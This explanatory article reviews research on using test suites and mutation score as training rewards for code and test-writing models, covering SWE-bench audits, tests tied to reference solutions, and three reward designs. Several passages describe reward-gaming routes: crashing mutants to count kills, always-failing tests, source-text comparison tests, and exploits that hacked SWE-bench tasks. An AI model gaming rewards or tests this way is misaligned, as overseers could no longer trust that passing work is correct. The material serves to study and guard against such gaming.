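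In one logic error, the agent's patch showed Django's "Save as new" button only to users with permission to both add and change records, though permission to add should be enough. In an incomplete fix to the algebra library SymPy, the agent was supposed to make operations on a subclass return objects of that subclass. It changed the main constructor but not the helper methods that also create objects.

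None of the categories is special-casing, unsurprisingly, since the agents solved benchmark tasks without seeing the tests or getting feedback from them. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on test-passing rewards encourages shallow fixes of this kind. Their data can't settle whether it does, because an honest programmer who overlooks a requirement makes the same mistakes.

Some rejections are also debatable. One task was to make Django pass a database password to a command-line program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches don't, and they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so these patches arguably do what the task required.

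Yao and colleagues' audit, which tied each new test to a stated requirement, rejected only 7.6% of passing runs on SWE-bench Verified. The audit covered newer agents, which may make fewer mistakes, but SWE-ABS's tests may also require more than the tasks do.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Yu and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 (10.6%) had tests tied to the reference solution. In one of these, pytest crashed when it tried to display binary data. The reference solution fixes the crash and also cuts the displayed text to 42 characters, a limit that isn't in the issue. A new test enforces this limit, so it would reject a correct fix that used the library's default limit of 240.

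The researchers corrected these tests before calculating their main results. If they had dropped the 53 tasks instead, the new tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. So even after the corrections, a tenth of the tasks accounts for almost a quarter of the rejections.

The over-specific tests got past both the model's review of its own tests and the equivalent mutants. Equivalent mutants are a weak safeguard because they tend to be near copies of the reference. In the example that Yu and colleagues print, the mutant differs only by a missing comment. A test tied to the reference will accept such a copy, and only a correct program written differently can expose the problem.

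Rajan ran into a more basic problem when trying to repair the SWE-bench tasks that the attacks had hacked. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests meant to block each exploit, but 61.9% of those tests failed on the reference patch. Rajan therefore added a gate that runs each test on the reference patch, discards any that fail, and asks for another attempt.

Rajan next checked whether each test blocks its exploit. A model did this first, reading both and voting three times. When Rajan then ran the tests, the model's approvals were wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that execution could decide. For tests that had passed the gate, the approvals were wrong in 16 of 42. According to the model, seven tasks had been repaired, but only one had.

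Running the code works much better than asking a model about it. In later work, Rajan accepted a repair test only if the reference passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This filter produced usable tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data and for all nine in Open-SWE-Traces.

But this procedure checks each test on only one correct program and one wrong program, so a test that rejects all other correct programs would still pass. Rajan cites SWEPatchTest, a study in which only 9.2% of model-written suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

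### A perfect score for a useless suite

An extreme example shows why mutation score can't detect false rejections. The leap-year suite could consist of one test that compares the program's text with the reference's:

```python
def test_source():
    assert inspect.getsource(is_leap) == REFERENCE_TEXT
```

The reference passes and all 17 mutants fail, so the mutation score is 100%. The test also rejects the lookup and every other wrong program, so its wrong-accept rate is zero. But it also rejects every correct program whose text differs from the reference, so a policy could earn the reward only by reproducing the reference character by character.

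Rejecting correct programs doesn't lower a suite's mutation score, because every mutant that counts towards the score is wrong. The only correct mutants are the equivalent ones, and the tester removes those before calculating the score. Mutation score therefore needs a second measure alongside it, such as the share of independently written correct programs that the suite accepts.

The table compares four suites with perfect mutation scores. The three wrong programs are the lookup, the patched rule with `y != 1900`, and the mutant with 200 in place of 400. The three correct alternatives are Python's own `calendar.isleap`, the version that uses 25 and 16 instead of 100 and 400, and a version that raises an error for years below 1.

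| Suite | Mutants killed, of 17 | Wrong programs accepted, of 3 | Correct alternatives accepted, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, 1999, 1900 and 2000 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| The same four, plus year 0 (expecting True) | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| The same four, plus 1800 and 2004 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Comparison of the source text | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The year 0 test catches the lookup, but it also rejects a careful program that raises an error for a year the task may not cover.

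False rejections also change the mix of programs that training rewards. Here c is the share of attempts that are correct, and f is the wrong-accept rate, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. A suite that accepts every correct program rewards f(1 − c)/c wrong programs for each correct one. If the tests reject a share g of the correct programs, this ratio rises to f(1 − c)/(c(1 − g)). When new tests are added to a suite that accepted every correct program and lower the wrong-accept rate from f to f′, wrong programs make up a smaller share of the rewards only if f′/f is below 1 − g. For example, tests that halve the wrong-accept rate improve the mix only if they reject less than half of the correct programs.

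That condition applies to each task separately, and a set of tasks with a low average g can still include a few where g is close to 1. On such a task, the policy could earn the reward only by reproducing the reference's quirks, such as the 42-character limit. Yu and colleagues did not train a model on their suites, so they did not test whether this happens.

### Three rewards for writing tests

Some developers now train models to write the tests, using mutation score as the main reward. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that writes tests one at a time. Each test is rewarded only for mutants that earlier tests did not kill. If the model wrote the leap-year tests in the order 1996, 1999, 1900, 2000, they would be credited with 7, 3, 4 and 3 mutants respectively. A test that kills no new mutants is penalized, and the penalty grows with the length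 of the suite.

On HumanEval+, training raised the share of mutants killed from 45.5% to 74.0% and reduced the average suite from 7.6 tests to 6.1. But the penalty can also discourage useful tests. A fifth leap-year test on 2004 or 1800 would kill no new mutant, so the model would lose reward for writing it, even though those two years expose the lookup and the patched rule.

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, trained models to write a whole suite at once. The basic reward is

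q = 0.2 × (share of tests that the reference passes) + 0.8 × (mutation score),

or 0 if the suite doesn't run. The trainer samples eight suites for each function. A suite earns a bonus if no other suite in the group is at least as good on both q and number of tests and better on one of them. On a benchmark of Python library functions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way killed 49.9% of mutants with 2.6 tests on average. The same base model trained with the MIST-RL method killed 31.3% with 4.7 tests.

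The model that Mohsin and colleagues trained writes both a repair and its tests. The reward for an attempt is

R = 3.0 × CORRECT + 1.0 × VERIF + 0.4 × EDIT + 0.2 × PROCESS.

CORRECT is 1 if the repair passes the benchmark's own tests and 0 otherwise. EDIT depends on where the model makes its changes, and PROCESS on whether it reproduces the bug before editing. VERIF scores the model's tests, T:

VERIF = |Kill(T)| / |S| + 0.5 × [T kills all of S] + h(T).

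S is a set of wrong programs: mutants of the model's own repair and failed repairs from its other attempts at the same issue. The bracket equals 1 if the tests reject every program in S and 0 otherwise. The term h(T) is −0.5 if the tests accept a wrong repair, −0.25 if they reject a correct one, and 0 otherwise. With eight programs in S, rejecting the seventh adds 0.125 to the reward and rejecting the eighth adds 0.625. The terms other than CORRECT can vary by at most 2.6 in total, so a correct repair always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, regardless of test quality.

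The benchmark's tests also determine which programs count as wrong. If a wrong mutant passes them, it never enters S. If the model's tests reject a wrong repair that passes the benchmark's tests, the model loses 0.25. This reward can therefore reproduce gaps in the benchmark's tests in the model's tests. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that their labels measure agreement with the benchmark's tests, not correctness.

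### Earning kills without testing better

The three rewards have different safeguards against tests that earn credit without checking much.

| | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto | Mohsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of mutants | Six kinds of fixed operator | Fixed operators | Fixed operators and a language model |
| What counts as a kill | The test fails | The test fails | An assertion fails (crashes don't count) |
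| If a test rejects the correct program | Penalty | Lower q, and negative credit for that test | Penalty |
| Control on redundant tests | Penalty for tests that kill nothing new | Bonus for small suites that kill many mutants | Assertions that kill the same mutant share the credit |

The simplest way to kill a mutant is to make it crash. One of the MIST-RL operators can replace a number with 0, and in Python `y % 0` raises an error. A test that calls the leap-year function on 1996 and 1900 without checking the answers would crash all three mutants made this way, and each crash would count as a kill.

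When Mohsin and colleagues let crashes count, the share of held-out issues that the model resolved on its first attempt fell from 43.0% to 39.6%, and the share of accepted repairs that were correct fell from 41.7% to 33.0%. The loophole therefore harmed training, although the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to provoke crashes on purpose.

Huang and colleagues left coverage out of their reward for a similar reason. A test that asserts only that the result `is not None` can run many lines while checking almost nothing. They present this as an argument for their design, not as behaviour they observed in training.

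A test that always fails would kill every mutant, so all three rewards penalize tests that reject the correct program. Ockhamareto's basic reward penalizes them only slightly. If half the tests in a suite fail on the reference, q falls by 0.1, which an extra 12.5 points of mutation score would offset. The trained models wrote many tests that the reference failed. When Huang and colleagues went from a 4-billion-parameter model to a 27-billion-parameter one, the mutation score rose from 49.9% to 61.0%, but the share of tests that the reference passed fell from 68.8% to 60.1%. On a benchmark of tests for large projects, that share was 57.6% for Ockhamareto and 85.0% for MIST-RL. The faulty tests mostly waste effort, because a trainer can discard them by running them on the reference.

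Tests that pass on the reference but reject other correct programs are harder to remove. Neither MIST-RL nor Ockhamareto runs the tests on correct alternatives during training, and both show the model the reference code. A test that compared source text would therefore earn credit for every mutant. Under Mohsin and colleagues' reward, it would also earn the maximum VERIF of 1.5 if the repair was correct and the test also ran the changed lines. None of the three papers reports a model that wrote such a test.

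Milder cases, such as the 42-character limit, are more plausible, because GPT-5 wrote them for SWE-ABS without being rewarded for it. It is not yet known whether training on mutation score makes them more common, but the results of Mohsin and colleagues are encouraging. On a fixed collection of repairs, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct repairs that the tests accepted from 72% to 80%, and the share of wrong repairs that they rejected from 73% to 87%.

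In another version of the training, each assertion lost credit for rejecting a repair known to be correct. The tests then accepted 84% of correct alternatives, up from 78%, and also rejected slightly more wrong repairs.

Some safeguards address problems that the papers do not demonstrate. MIST-RL gives a small bonus for specific assertions, such as exact comparisons, and caps it so that the model can't keep increasing its reward by adding more of them. Ockhamareto penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point, which Huang and colleagues describe as a protection against reward hacking.

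### Learning the operators

The best-documented weakness is that a model can learn to kill the mutants it trains on without getting equally good at catching other errors. Mohsin and colleagues trained four versions of their model, each with a different source of mutants. For each version, they measured how often its tests ended up killing every mutant of a training task, and how many newly generated mutants its tests caught on tasks outside the training set.

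| Mutants used in training | Training tasks with every mutant killed | New mutants caught on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed operators only | 100% | 66% |
| Operators and a weak model | 99% | 71% |
| Operators and a model related to the policy | 95% | 78% |
| Operators and Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 85% |

The version with the perfect training score did worst on new mutants. Its score fell 34 points, from 100% to 66%, and part of that fall may reflect unfamiliar tasks. But the other versions were also tested on unfamiliar tasks, and their scores fell less, by 28 points with the weak model's mutants, 17 with the related model's and 3 with Claude Opus 4.8's. The Claude Opus 4.8 version might have an advantage if the new mutants resembled that model's mutants.

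The repair results, which don't depend on mutants, support the same conclusion. When the model trained on fixed operators alone, 35.0% of the repairs its tests accepted were correct, compared with 41.7% when it also trained with Claude Opus 4.8's mutants. With fixed operators alone, it also resolved fewer issues on the first attempt, 40.4% compared with 43.0%.

The usual statistical bound would not have revealed the problem, because it only covers mutants from the same source as those tested. The tests trained on fixed operators killed all 64 mutants, which gave an upper bound of 4.6% on the share that would survive. The other versions had a looser bound of 8.9%, based on 32 mutants. But the tests trained on fixed operators missed a third of the new mutants.

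Training on mutants from fixed operators can still help a model's tests catch human mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested their model on programming-contest problems, using contestants' wrong submissions instead of mutants. Its tests rejected 44.6% of these submissions, compared with 11.6% for the untrained model and 32.4% for MIST-RL. Much of that gain may come from learning to write valid tests, since the share of tests that passed on the correct solution rose from 13.8% to 61.5%.

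Zhu and colleagues also used their model's tests to choose among candidate programs for the 164 HumanEval+ problems. With ten candidates per problem, the tests from MIST-RL led to a correct choice on 48.8% of the problems, compared with 45.7% for the model before training, a gain of five problems. With twenty candidates, the gain was two problems. Training had raised the mutation score by 28.5 points but made the tests only slightly better at picking out correct programs. A trainer who uses such a model to write reward tests should evaluate those tests on wrong programs from a source the model never trained on, and on correct programs it has not seen.
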